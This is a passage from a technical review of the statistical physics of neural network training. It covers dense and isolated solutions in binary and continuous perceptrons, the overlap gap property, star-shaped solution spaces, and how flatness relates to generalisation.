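Suppose the data give a weight a slight preference for +1 (m = 0.2). With three copies and tanh γ = 0.5, the extra message is 0.10. Strengthening the attraction to tanh γ = 0.9 raises it to 0.31, and using seven copies as well raises it to 0.72. The combined magnetisation is then about 0.80. As this happens to all the weights, the estimates narrow from the whole solution space to a single region where many copies could fit the data at once. With a single copy (y = 1), the extra message is zero and the algorithm is ordinary belief propagation.

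Baldassi and colleagues checked this narrowing on perceptrons with 1,001 weights at α = 0.6. As γ increased, the average overlap between copies moved from the value that the replica method predicts for different clusters to the value for a single cluster, so the algorithm had settled into one of several dense regions.

The same calculation partly explains the older reinforced belief propagation, in which the extra message comes from the weight's own magnetisation in the previous step. At infinite γ and for a suitable choice of y, this algorithm has the same fixed points as focusing belief propagation. Baldassi and colleagues call the match somewhat incidental, because it depends on the approximation that all copies send the same messages, and they say that focusing belief propagation is not fully understood either. SBPI is harder still to explain this way, because it drastically simplifies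 the reinforced algorithm and its rules don't refer to neighbouring solutions.

### Which clusters mathematicians have proved to exist

*Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proved that at low constraint density, both the symmetric and the ordinary binary perceptron have a rare connected cluster of almost maximal diameter, meaning that it contains solutions that differ in nearly all their weights. It also proved that an efficient algorithm, which sets the weights in stages by majority vote, finds solutions in such a cluster with high probability. This confirms the central claim of 2015 without the replica method, but only at very low densities. For the symmetric model with a narrow band, the proof covers α up to the order of κ^10.

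Large clusters cannot be the whole explanation, because they also exist at densities where no known algorithm works. Abbe and colleagues proved that the symmetric perceptron has clusters whose diameter is a fixed fraction of N even close to capacity. For the ordinary perceptron, they needed additional assumptions. Easy densities may therefore differ from hard ones in how far the clusters extend and how they connect.

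### The overlap gap property

A solution space has the overlap gap property if every pair of solutions is either close together or far apart, with no pair in an intermediate range of distances. Isolation is a weaker condition because it concerns only typical solutions, whereas the overlap gap property must hold for every pair, including pairs with rare solutions.

The quantities from the previous section are enough to find such a gap in the symmetric perceptron. The expected number of pairs of solutions that differ in a fraction d of the weights is

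exp{ N [ ln 2 + H(d) + α ln P + α ln(1 − p(d)) ] }.

At κ = 1 and α = 1.75, just below the capacity of 1.816, the exponent is negative for every d between about 0.2% and 7%, so a large network almost certainly has no two solutions that differ in that fraction of their weights. This also limits the size of the clusters that Abbe and colleagues found near capacity. A path of single flips can't skip this range of distances, so at this α, any two solutions in a cluster connected by single flips can differ in at most about 0.2% of their weights.

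Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues proved in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) that at κ = 1 the gap exists for α ≥ 1.71. Triples of solutions at nearly equal distances from one another disappear at α = 1.667, and larger groups may disappear at even lower α.

The gap causes stable algorithms to fail. An algorithm is stable if a small change in the training data causes only a small change in its output. Suppose we change one training set into an unrelated one in many small steps and run the algorithm after each step. The output moves only slightly each time but ends up far from where it began, so at some step its distance from the first output must fall in the gap. Gamarnik and colleagues proved that no two solutions are separated by such a distance, even if they belong to different training sets along the way, so the algorithm must have failed to find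 a solution at some step.

They also proved that online algorithms fail at sufficiently high densities. An online algorithm here fixes the weights one at a time, and each choice depends only on the inputs to the weights considered so far.

Neither result covers all efficient algorithms. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves random systems of linear equations even though they have an overlap gap. Gamarnik and colleagues consider such cases exceptional and conjecture that the gap for large groups of solutions marks the true limit of efficient search in the symmetric perceptron when κ is small.

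### Finding a solution is easier than sampling one

Stable algorithms can't sample uniformly from the symmetric perceptron's solutions, even at low densities, where algorithms easily find a solution. This follows from the same kind of counting argument.

Suppose w is a typical solution at α = 1 and κ = 1, and we add a little fresh noise to every input, so that each scaled sum shifts by about 0.1. This breaks nearly 3% of the constraints, or about 285 of them in a network with 10,000 weights, so w is no longer a solution. A setting close to w is affected by both the flipped weights and the noise, so it is even less likely to satisfy all the constraints than it was without the noise. The nearest solution to the new problem therefore still differs from w in at least about 1.1% of the weights. The same holds for any fixed amount of noise, however small, once the network is large enough.

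When a stable algorithm finds solutions, they must be atypical. If it returned typical solutions, a tiny change in the data would change more than 1% of the weights in its output, which contradicts its stability. The argument works at every positive α, although the minimum change in the weights shrinks as α falls.

In their 2026 review, Zecchina and Perrupato make the stronger claim that any algorithm aimed at the isolated solutions takes time exponential in N. The argument above doesn't establish this, because an efficient algorithm could be unstable. The 2026 preprint *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* extends the evidence to online algorithms.

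### Does the local-entropy threshold match the point where algorithms fail?

Zecchina and Perrupato conjecture that the break-up of the densest clusters creates an overlap gap. If so, the point where local entropy stops rising steadily with distance would be a limit for all efficient algorithms. The available numbers are close but don't coincide.

| Model | Local entropy stops rising steadily | Evidence on algorithms | Limit for solutions |
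|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random labels | α ≈ 0.77 | Best solvers of 2015 reach about 0.75 | 0.833 |
| Ordinary, with a teacher | α ≈ 1.1 | Solvers do poorly from about 1 to 1.5 | 1.245, after which only the teacher is left |
| Symmetric, κ = 1 | α ≈ 1.58 | Stable algorithms face a proved gap from 1.667 | 1.816 |

With random labels, the agreement is about as good as one could expect, since 0.77 comes from an approximate replica calculation and 0.75 from tests on finite networks. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) notes that no efficient algorithm is known to work near capacity, but that better algorithms might still close the gap. Rigorous guarantees cover only much smaller α than the experiments reach. According to Gamarnik and colleagues, the best proved result for the ordinary perceptron in 2022 was an algorithm that works for α below 0.005. They also left open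 whether the ordinary perceptron has an overlap gap at all.

In the teacher-student model, however, the solvers do well again above α of about 1.5, although the only solution left is the teacher, which is isolated. So an isolated solution is not always hard to find, since enough labelled examples can guide a solver to it. The solvers do poorly between 1.245 and 1.5, possibly because the replica calculation still has a metastable state there, a remnant of the typical students that no longer fit the data. Local entropy can explain only the start of the hard range.

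For the symmetric perceptron at κ = 1, the order of the thresholds fits the conjecture. The replica value of 1.58 lies below the densities at which pairs and triples of solutions are provably forbidden, and gaps for larger groups could begin at even lower densities. But Baldassi and colleagues' analysis is nearly rigorous only for pairs, and they noted in 2019 that nobody had directly observed the fragmented clusters in large ordinary perceptrons. If the conjecture is right, nobody has observed them because they are too hard to find.

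There was also reason to doubt the replica evidence, because for years the standard one-step calculation found no large clusters in the binary perceptron, although it should detect every cluster, including the rare ones. Barbier and colleagues traced this to a parameter that controls which clusters the calculation counts. Its equilibrium value always lies between 0 and 1, but the rare clusters appear only at much larger values. The calculation found them when the researchers allowed such values.

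Related evidence comes from a recurrent network, in which neurons repeatedly update one another through random connections and each neuron also feeds back on itself. Scardecchia calculated in 2025 that dense clusters of fixed points, states that the updates leave unchanged, appear once the self-feedback passes a critical strength of around 0.1. Focusing belief propagation can reach these clusters. The network's own simple dynamics reaches them only at a higher strength, about 0.8 according to Zecchina and Perrupato. The point where the clusters appear may be the limit for the best algorithms, with cruder ones failing before they reach it, as SBPI does at 0.69 in the perceptron.

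The comparison is most precise for the symmetric perceptron with a very narrow band. Barbier and colleagues looked at the solutions around a centre with the smallest possible sums. In the limit of small α, the local entropy rises steadily with distance only if κ exceeds 1.429√(α/ln(1/α)). If κ is below 1.239√(α/ln(1/α)), there are no solutions over a range of distances. For κ = 0.01, these formulas give thresholds at α of about 0.0004 and 0.0005, while solutions exist up to about 0.14. The overlap gap that Gamarnik and colleagues proved begins at a density of the same order, κ² ln(1/κ).

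Algorithms are known to succeed only up to a constant times κ², which is smaller than the local-entropy threshold by a logarithmic factor. Bansal and Spencer proved this guarantee for an online algorithm, assuming inputs of ±1 instead of Gaussian ones. Barbier and colleagues point out two ways to close the gap. Either someone finds an efficient algorithm that works up to the threshold, or search is already hard below it, in which case local entropy does not indicate where the difficulty begins. *A large deviation view of stationarized fully lifted blirp interpolation* (Stojnic, 2025) offers new tools for calculating local entropies, but deciding between the two possibilities also requires progress on the algorithms.

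## Does the picture hold for continuous weights and several layers?

The picture holds only in part. In the continuous models that physicists can solve, typical solutions are not isolated, but the solutions surrounded by the widest regions of other solutions are still exponentially rare, and gradient training still tends towards them. Networks with one hidden layer show a similar arrangement when they have many more weights than training examples. For deep networks, researchers have experimented on trained solutions but have no comparable count of all solutions.

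### Width instead of isolation

The smallest possible change to a binary perceptron is one weight flip, whereas continuous weights can change by any amount. If every training example satisfies its constraint with even a little slack, a small enough change to the continuous weights keeps all of them satisfied. Such a solution therefore always has others around it, though the volume they occupy varies.

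In the ordinary spherical perceptron, all the solutions form one convex region. To get a harder problem with continuous weights, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, studied the same perceptron with a negative margin. A weight vector w on the sphere is a solution if

(w · x_μ)/√N ≥ κ, with κ < 0,

for every random input x_μ. (Multiplying each input by its label removes the labels from the problem.) An example may therefore lie slightly on the wrong side of the decision boundary. At a negative margin, each example eliminates a cap smaller than half of the sphere, and what remains outside many caps is not convex.

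As in the binary perceptron, the constraints reduce the entropy by an amount proportional to √d at a short distance d from a typical solution, where d = (1 − q)/2 for two vectors with overlap q. But on the sphere, moving away gains much more entropy. The volume of all settings at distance d is proportional to e^((N/2) ln[4d(1 − d)]), so doubling a short distance always adds about 0.35 to the entropy per weight. At short distances this is far more than the constraints subtract, so the volume of solutions grows with distance. The replica calculations of Baldassi and colleagues give a positive volume of solutions at every distance from a typical solution, up to capacity. A negative local entropy here means only that the volume is small, whereas in a binary model it means that there are no solutions.

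Solutions still differ enormously in width. Suppose a perceptron has 1,000 weights, α = 1 and κ = −0.5, and we move its weights in a random direction until their overlap with the starting point is 0.98. The probability that it still fits all the data is around 10⁻²⁰ if it started at a typical solution, and about 2% if it started at a solution whose scaled sums are all above −0.17. These wider solutions are rare in the same sense as before, since typical solutions occupy more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as much volume.

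As α approaches capacity, replica symmetry breaks here too, but typical solutions form clusters instead of the scattered points of the binary model. For moderately negative margins, Baldassi and colleagues describe a hierarchy of clusters within clusters, known as full RSB. For very negative margins, the solutions pass through several kinds of clustering before they reach that state.

### A star-shaped set of solutions

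A set is star-shaped if it has at least one point that can be joined to every other point by a straight line inside the set. All such points form the kernel. Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, found that at low α the solutions have nearly this shape, with a kernel of rare high-margin solutions. On a sphere, straight lines are replaced by geodesics, the shortest paths along the surface. One can trace a geodesic by mixing two weight vectors in changing proportions and stretching each mixture back to the surface.

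The stretching is what causes errors. Take two solutions with overlap q whose scaled sums are all at least k. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, every sum is an average of two numbers that are at least k, so it is at least k too. But the midpoint lies inside the sphere, at √((1 + q)/2) of the radius, and stretching it divides every sum by that factor. When k is negative, this pushes the lowest sums further down. The whole path is free of errors if

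k ≥ κ √((1 + q)/2).

Typical solutions have k = κ and can't meet this condition. At α = 1 and κ = −0.5, two typical solutions have an overlap of about 0.26, so stretching can lower a sum from −0.5 to −0.63. Annesi and colleagues used the replica method to show that a positive fraction of the examples fail all along the path between two such solutions.

A similar argument gives the kernel. Let p be the overlap between a typical solution and a solution with a higher margin k. Moving a small fraction ε of the way towards the second solution raises the lowest possible sum by ε(k − κ), and the stretching lowers it by ε|κ|(1 − p). The gain at least offsets the loss if k ≥ κp, and the rest of the path then also stays within the set of solutions. The table gives the thresholds for the same example.

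| Margin of the solutions (α = 1, κ = −0.5) | Which paths are free of errors |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (typical) | None between two typical solutions |
| Above about −0.40 | The geodesic between any two of them |
| Above about −0.30 | Every mixture of any number of them, so the region is convex |
| Above about −0.17 | Also the geodesic to almost any typical solution |

Two typical solutions are therefore connected by a path that bends once and passes through the kernel. Their sharp separation on the direct path is weak evidence about whether they belong to the same cluster.

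This calculation assumes replica symmetry, so it applies only at densities below the point where that symmetry breaks. It also covers almost all solutions, but not every one. A solution whose overlap with the kernel is unusually low needs a partner with a higher margin, and such a partner may not exist near capacity.

### Where gradient descent ends in this set

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the loss on a small random part of the training data. Annesi and colleagues applied it to the negative perceptron with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the sums grow, even after an example fits. They stopped each run as soon as it reached a solution. At low α, the geodesics between solutions from different random starting points were already free of errors, so SGD had entered the convex region directly. When they started SGD from nearly typical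 solutions, the errors on the path between the solutions disappeared within a few passes through the data.

Other algorithms found different kinds of solutions. Careful simulated annealing produced nearly typical solutions, which stayed directly connected to the high-margin ones until close to the density at which replica symmetry breaks. The classic perceptron algorithm, which corrects the weights only when an example fails, left many sums right at the limit when its steps were small. Its solutions were even less robust than typical ones and lost the connection at a lower density. SGD solutions stayed connected longest, up to a density α of about 4.2.

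Baldassi and colleagues report that, at about the same density, the local entropy around the highest-margin solutions stops rising steadily with distance. They also trained perceptrons with 2,000 weights using a different loss, and found that errors appeared near this density on the paths between SGD solutions. Curved paths without errors may still exist at higher densities.

In the binary perceptron, no known algorithm gets past the corresponding threshold. With continuous weights, both SGD and focusing belief propagation got past it in tests with 1,000 weights. They also seemed to reach capacity, but the evidence for this is limited because the exact capacity is unknown. The replica-symmetric value at κ = −0.5 is about 4.8, which is too high, and the more accurate one-step calculation of Baldassi and colleagues gives only an upper bound. They also cite an algorithm by El Alaoui and Sellke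 that provably works arbitrarily close to capacity if the problem has no overlap gap, but nobody has settled whether it has one. If these results hold up, continuous perceptrons can be trained without a wide connected core, though such a core explains which solutions SGD tends to find.

### Two layers: the committee machine

A committee machine has a layer of hidden units whose outputs a fixed rule combines into one answer. In the tree version, each of K hidden units receives its own N/K inputs, and the network outputs the sign of

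(1/√K) Σ_l c_l φ(h_l),

where h_l is the weighted sum at hidden unit l, φ is the function that the unit applies to it, and the c_l are fixed at +1 or −1. Training changes only the N weights of the hidden units. Even at zero margin, this problem is not convex.

Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina analysed wide tree committees for general φ in 2019. In the limit of many hidden units, φ enters the calculation only through Δ(q), the average product of a hidden unit's outputs in two networks with overlap q. For smooth enough φ, and with weights of average square 1, the replica-symmetric capacity is

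α_c = 2Δ′(1) / (Δ(1) − Δ(0)).

A linear unit has Δ(q) = q, which gives the perceptron's capacity of 2. For ReLU units, the capacity is 2π/(π − 1), or about 2.93. For sign units, the slope of Δ is infinite at q = 1, so the formula gives no finite capacity for an infinitely wide network.

The same function shows why the choice of unit affects the width of solutions. If we change the weights until their overlap with the old ones is 0.99, a wide committee of sign units changes its answer on about 14% of random inputs, and one with ReLU units on about 5%. A small change in the weights can flip a sign unit's output but changes a ReLU unit's output only slightly. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2019 paper reached a consistent conclusion, that ReLU networks have wider and flatter minima than networks with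 sign units.

The value of 2.93 is too high because replica symmetry breaks before capacity. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025) solved the full RSB equations numerically, and Zambon and colleagues give the result as about 2.65. Zambon and colleagues also report that gradient descent fails well below that, at α of about 1.8 in their own network. Continuous weights therefore don't guarantee that training works up to capacity, although the experiments on the negative perceptron might suggest that they do.

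### Sampling a two-layer network

Zambon and colleagues studied a tree committee with 1,000 inputs and 50 ReLU units, trained on random labels. They mainly used hybrid Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle and the loss as its potential energy. The method gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a while, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that depends on a chosen temperature. Unlike gradient descent, it samples from a known distribution if it runs long enough to move freely through weight space.

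At α = 1.8, gradient descent found solutions with overlaps of about 0.6, and each low-temperature sampling run stayed close to the solution where it started. To test whether barriers separated these solutions, the researchers ran pairs of particles from different solutions and penalised any move that increased the distance between them. Straight lines between the solutions crossed high barriers, but the pairs met without misclassifying any training example. The solutions were therefore connected by winding paths that the ordinary sampler had not found.

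The meeting points had a slightly lower loss than the original solutions and were more similar to one another. The researchers then coupled five solutions and gradually pulled them together, as in the replicated algorithms for the binary perceptron. These runs ended in a still narrower central region, with overlaps of about 0.90 between end points, though direct lines between them still crossed small barriers. These results suggest that the solution region has a compact, uneven centre with spikes, and that gradient descent ends on the spikes.

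At α = 0.2, with five weights per training example, the sampler no longer got stuck, and the direct path between two low-temperature samples had no barrier. For infinitely wide networks at α = 0.1, a replica-symmetric calculation gave, for both ReLU and sign units, the same star shape as in the negative perceptron. The direct path between two typical solutions contained errors, but the direct paths from both to a solution with a large enough margin did not. Solutions sampled at low temperature with the cross-entropy loss lay deep inside the convex region.

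Both α and the algorithm therefore affect whether a trained solution lies in the core or on a spike. The spiky picture is less certain than the star shape because it comes from following a limited number of gradient-descent solutions. The sampler could not move freely, so it did not measure how common these solutions are.

Random inputs are another limitation, so Zambon and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 820 small photographs of cats and dogs. Each of 32 hidden units received one row of pixels. Gradient descent now failed at a density of only α = 0.8, and the experiment was again run just below that point. The spikes remained, the centre was larger and the barriers were more irregular. The survival of the geometry on real images is encouraging, but the experiment used one small data set and a network poorly suited to recognising animals.

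### One function, many points in weight space

In an ordinary network, unlike the tree committee, all hidden units in a layer receive the same inputs, so swapping two of them together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. A network with one layer of 50 different hidden units therefore has 50!, or about 3 × 10^64, equivalent weight settings. Many of these are far apart, since swapping unrelated units can reduce the overlap between two copies to nearly zero.

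These copies hardly affect which solutions are typical, because every function with 50 different hidden units has the same number of them. With 1,000 inputs per unit, they add only 0.003 per weight to the entropy. But they can badly mislead researchers who study clusters. Halfway between a network and a reordered copy, each hidden unit is an average of two unrelated units, and the network may misclassify the training data. There would then be a barrier between two weight settings that compute the same function.

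Rescaling ReLU units, as described in the first section, is a continuous symmetry. It connects equivalent weight settings by a smooth path, so it doesn't create separate clusters, but it does distort distances and widths.

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, removed both symmetries before comparing trained networks:

1. For each hidden unit, divide the incoming weights by their length and multiply the outgoing weights by the same number. The unit then has incoming weights of length 1.
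2. Rescale the last layer to a standard length, which doesn't change the predicted class.
3. Starting from the first layer, reorder the second network's hidden units so that their weights match those of the first network as closely as possible.
4. Follow the geodesic between the two networks and measure the training error along it.

They applied this to fully connected and convolutional networks on real and synthetic data, using three training methods. Ordinary SGD gave standard solutions, a version that coupled several copies of the network gave flatter ones, and training from a deliberately bad starting point gave sharper ones. After removing the symmetries, they found that flatter solutions were closer to one another and had lower barriers between them. With few exceptions, they could also connect two solutions by a path with a single bend and almost no training errors. To find the bend,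 they took the midpoint between the two networks and trained it until it fitted the data. Networks with binary weights behaved similarly.

Pittorino and colleagues report that these patterns were visible and stable only after they removed the symmetries. The matching is approximate because it works layer by layer and ignores the bias terms, which may explain some of the remaining barriers. The results are consistent with a star-shaped set, but all the solutions came from training rather than from sampling the flat measure. The experiments therefore can't establish what typical solutions of a deep network look like or how rare the flat solutions are.

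### How far this reaches towards deep networks

The exact results all concern networks with at most one hidden layer, and most use random labels. The hidden units in a tree committee are trained, but on random labels, which contain no pattern to learn. In the random-features model, which has meaningful labels, the hidden units are fixed in advance. Neither case covers learning useful features of structured data through several layers, which is the main use of deep networks.

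A different line of work starts from the statistics of the network's outputs. If each layer grows infinitely wide while the training set stays the same size, a deep network becomes a Gaussian process, a well-understood statistical model. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) analyses the case where the layer widths and the training set size are comparable, as they often are in real networks. The thesis gives a closed formula for the test error of a network with one hidden layer on regression tasks, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. For deeper networks it gives only an approximate partition function, the weighted sum over all weight settings that replaces the number of solutions Z. Ariosto calls the part on how networks learn features preliminary.

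Baldassi and colleagues expect the differences between discrete and continuous weights to become less evident in deep networks, but say this needs more analytical work. Zambon and colleagues cite two numerical studies from 2024 that suggest a star-shaped solution space in deep networks, but their own calculation supports this only for a single, very wide hidden layer.

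## Do the rare, dense solutions predict new data better than the typical ones?

In perceptrons that learn from a teacher, a solution from a rare, dense region predicts new data better than a single typical solution does. The average of many typical solutions does even better. The evidence is weaker for ordinary deep networks because it relies on flatness, which depends on the choice of coordinates and on which solutions researchers compare. All the test data in this section come from the same distribution as the training data.

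### From overlap to test error

Suppose a teacher and a student perceptron have overlap R. Their outputs depend only on the input's dot products with their two weight vectors, and therefore only on the input's projection onto the plane containing those vectors. If the inputs are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, the projection is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane.

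The teacher's output changes sign along one line in the plane, and the student's along another. The lines cross at the angle θ = arccos R between the weight vectors. The two perceptrons disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover an angle of 2θ out of 2π. The test error, as in the earlier examples, is therefore

ε = arccos(R)/π.

An overlap of R = 0 gives an error of 50%, and R = 0.8 gives 20.5%. The error falls slowly until R is very close to 1, and it is still 4.5% at R = 0.99.

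### One typical solution and the average of many

As explained earlier, the training data gives no way to tell a randomly drawn teacher from a typical solution. Any student computed from the training data alone must therefore overlap with the teacher, on average, as much as it does with a typical solution. For example, if typical solutions have an overlap of 0.8 with one another, they also have an overlap of 0.8 with the teacher.

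Now add up the weight vectors of k typical solutions and use the sum as a new student. If typical solutions have overlap q with one another and R with the teacher, the sum has an overlap with the teacher of

kR / √(k + k(k − 1)q),

which approaches R/√q as k grows. The table gives the values for R = q = 0.8.

| Typical solutions averaged | Overlap with the teacher | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 20.5% |
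| 2 | 0.84 | 18.1% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 15.5% |
| All | 0.89 | 14.8% |

Each solution consists of a part that all the solutions share and a part of its own. The individual parts are unrelated to the teacher, and they cancel when the solutions are added together.

The average of the typical solutions is also the best possible predictor in this setting, given the same training data. If a fraction f of the typical solutions outputs +1 on a new input, the correct label is +1 with probability f. In a large perceptron, the averaged weights give the majority answer, which is wrong with probability f or 1 − f, whichever is smaller. A single typical solution is wrong with probability 2f(1 − f), which is at most twice as high.

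The average of binary weight vectors isn't binary, so it is not one of the solutions. The best binary student gives each weight the sign it has in most typical solutions. Just below the threshold where the teacher becomes the only solution, the replica formulas give this student an error of about 21%, compared with 26% for a typical solution and 19% for the average. A rare binary solution can't have an error below 21% there unless it is chosen using information other than the training data.

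### The comparison of 2015

In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues calculated the test errors of several kinds of solution in the binary teacher-student model. Typical solutions had the highest error. Solutions with the most neighbours at a short distance had a lower error, close to that of the solutions the SBPI algorithm found in perceptrons with 10,001 weights. The average over all solutions had the lowest error.

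Among the rare solutions, the error also depended on the distance d at which the calculation counted neighbours. It fell as d increased and stopped falling once the local entropy equalled the entropy of all the solutions. At that distance nearly all the typical solutions count as neighbours, so the calculation selects a solution near the centre of the set. Such a solution has a low error because a student's overlap with the teacher equals its overlap with typical solutions. A high local density at short range also indicates a central position, but less directly.

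The teacher is also isolated and makes no errors, so isolation itself doesn't cause them. But nothing in the training data distinguishes the teacher from the other isolated solutions.

They also trained a multilayer network with about 10 million binary weights on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. It fitted all the training images and reached a test error of 1.25%. When they moved at random from such a trained solution through neighbouring solutions, the later ones predicted worse than the first. This agrees with the perceptron result, although the random walk sampled only solutions connected to the trained one.

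### A student with more weights than the teacher

In the ordinary teacher-student model, the student has as many weights as the teacher, so it isn't possible to enlarge the student while keeping the task the same. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning through atypical phase transitions in overparameterized neural networks*, used a random-features model to separate the two:

1. Each input consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, and a teacher with D binary weights labels it.
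2. A fixed random matrix mixes the D numbers into N sums, and the signs of the sums become the features.
3. A student with N binary weights sees only the features and has to reproduce the labels.

The number of training examples per teacher weight, α_T, describes the task. The constraint density α is still the number of examples per student weight, so making the student larger lowers α. For example, D = 201 and α_T = 3 give 603 training examples, so a student at α = 0.05 has 12,060 weights.

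As the student grows, solutions begin to exist at the interpolation threshold, and wide regions dense with solutions appear later, at the local-entropy transition. For α_T = 2, replica calculations place these transitions at about α = 1.045 and α = 0.906, where α is the number of training examples per weight. With 1,000 training examples, solutions therefore exist once the student has about 957 weights, but the wide regions need about 1,104.

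To locate the second transition, the researchers took solutions with the largest possible margin and counted the other solutions at each distance. When α is below 0.906, the local entropy rises steadily with distance, so even the neighbourhoods of these solutions extend over long distances. Above 0.906, the curve dips, and the regions around the high-margin solutions are disconnected. The method may slightly underestimate the transition's α, because other rare solutions could have wider surroundings.

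In this model, typical solutions remain isolated and exponentially outnumber the wide, accessible ones however many weights the student has, even when it has far more weights than examples.

### Errors in the random-features model

The overlap formula needs a small change here, because the teacher and student have weight vectors of different lengths. The weighted sums replace the vectors. If the teacher's sum has variance 1, let M be its covariance with the student's sum, Q_d the variance of the student's sum, and Q the covariance between the sums of two typical students. The test errors are

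ε(one solution) = arccos(M/√Q_d)/π, ε(average) = arccos(M/√Q)/π.

Because each feature is the sign of a sum, about 64% of its variance is linear in the input, and the remaining 36% acts like independent noise. Averaging many students removes this noise along with their other individual differences.

Solving the equations for α_T = 3 and a very large student gives an error of about 29% for one typical solution and about 15% for the average. Two typical students disagree on about 35% of new inputs. Their weight vectors have an overlap close to zero, even though the students have partly learned the same function.

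Typical solutions have lower errors when a larger margin is required than when none is. The part of a solution's sum related to the teacher can be larger, while the noise from the features stays about the same. With enough student weights, requiring a positive margin also improves the average of the solutions. This can't happen in the ordinary model, where the average of all solutions is already optimal. The argument for optimality doesn't apply here because the teacher is not one of the possible students.

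Baldassi and colleagues tested four algorithms with D = 201: simulated annealing, focusing belief propagation, SBPI and BinaryNet (a form of SGD adapted to binary weights). At α_T = 3, none of them could fit the data before the student was large enough to pass the local-entropy transition.

| Solution or algorithm | Test error with a very large student |
|---|---|
| One typical solution | About 29% at α_T = 3 |
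| Simulated annealing, when it succeeds | Matches a typical solution |
| SBPI and BinaryNet | Much lower than simulated annealing |
| Focusing belief propagation | Close to the average of typical solutions |
| Average of typical solutions, no margin required | About 15% at α_T = 3 |

A single rare solution can therefore predict almost as well as the average of all the typical ones. Simulated annealing is the most useful comparison because it shows that a large student can fit the data without reaching the lower error. It found solutions only because the networks were small, and it stopped finding them when the researchers enlarged the network and the training set together.

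They also trained networks for which they couldn't calculate the typical error. In a tree committee with nine hidden units and continuous weights, focusing belief propagation found flatter solutions than SGD, with slightly lower test error. In deeper networks trained on digits and on small colour photographs, the solutions became flatter and predicted better as the networks grew. These results are consistent with the theory, but all the deep solutions came from training, so we can't tell from them how typical solutions of the same networks would perform. Larger networks may also predict better for reasons other than flatness.

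### Flatness depends on the coordinates

Researchers often compare trained solutions for deep networks by flatness, or how little the training loss rises when the weights change. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) rescaled ReLU units to show that the usual measures of flatness can't determine how well a network predicts.

The smallest example has one hidden ReLU unit. For a positive input x, its output is abx, where a and b are positive weights. If the training data require ab = 1, the loss can be (ab − 1)². The weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 both fit the data perfectly and compute the same function, but the largest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second.

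Measuring volume instead of curvature doesn't solve the problem. The points where the loss is below some small tolerance form a strip around the curve ab = 1. The strip gets narrower as a grows, but its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved the corresponding result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers belongs to a connected low-loss region of infinite volume, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

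This objection doesn't affect the perceptron results, because rescaling isn't possible there. Baldassi and colleagues removed the freedom to rescale their deep networks before comparing solutions, as Pittorino and colleagues did.

Another reply is to use a measure that rescaling doesn't change. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes one based on the curvature of the loss. Its value stays the same when the layers are multiplied by positive factors whose product is one. But invariance alone doesn't make a measure a good predictor. The paper also notes that measures with this property can differ in how well they track test error.

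A third reply is that the rescaled networks are artificial and training doesn't usually produce them. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) makes this argument and cites a comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2019), in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of test performance among more than 40 candidates. It also cites sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights and often improves test accuracy. These results are good evidence that flatness is useful for comparing networks trained in the usual ways. They don't show that flatness causes the better predictions, since a training method can change other properties of the network at the same time.

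### Sharp solutions from larger training sets

Rescaling produces sharp solutions that predict exactly as well as flat ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used ordinary training on more data to find sharp solutions that predict much better than flat ones.

They trained one network on a small part of a data set and others on larger parts, then estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each solution, using the loss on the small part alone. From each solution, they moved in 500 random directions until this loss passed a threshold, and they estimated the volume from the distances. They adjusted the directions for the scale of the weights in each layer. The method counts only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the low-loss region, so it underestimates the full volume. The longest distance also dominates the estimate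 because the space has many dimensions.

On MNIST, a network trained on all 60,000 training images reached a test accuracy of 97.7%, and one trained on 60 images reached 67.5%. Both fitted the 60 images. In the loss landscape of those images, the solution from the small training set had a much larger volume, and random steps from it went further before the loss passed the threshold. The result was similar for small colour photographs. The difference is too consistent to be explained by a few unusual directions.

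The perceptron theory helps explain this result. In the binary perceptron, the teacher is an isolated solution that makes no errors at all. A solution trained on 60,000 images is similar in that it depends on information that the 60 images don't contain. Width may help to choose among the solutions that one can find from a given training set, but it can't replace the missing examples. The experiment refutes the claim that the widest solution always predicts best, but it doesn't show that someone with only 60 images should look for a sharp one.

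Fan and colleagues report evidence against seeking sharp solutions in general. When they added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, training found solutions that still fitted the original data but had less volume and predicted poorly. With the training set fixed, SAM found solutions with more volume and modestly better test accuracy than ordinary training did. Small training batches had a similar effect. Most sharp solutions therefore seem to predict poorly, even though some predict better than any flat solution that training finds.

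Fan and colleagues' results on modular arithmetic are harder to explain by missing data. Networks trained on this task can show "grokking", in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted the training examples. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the same data, the training loss hardly changed and the test accuracy rose sharply, while the volume around the solution shrank steadily. They suggest that the final network uses a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the task, and that a simple rule need not occupy a wide region of weight space. They saw no comparable loss of volume from longer training on MNIST, so the shrinkage may occur only in tasks with an exact rule to learn.

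## How does gradient training choose among the solutions that fit?

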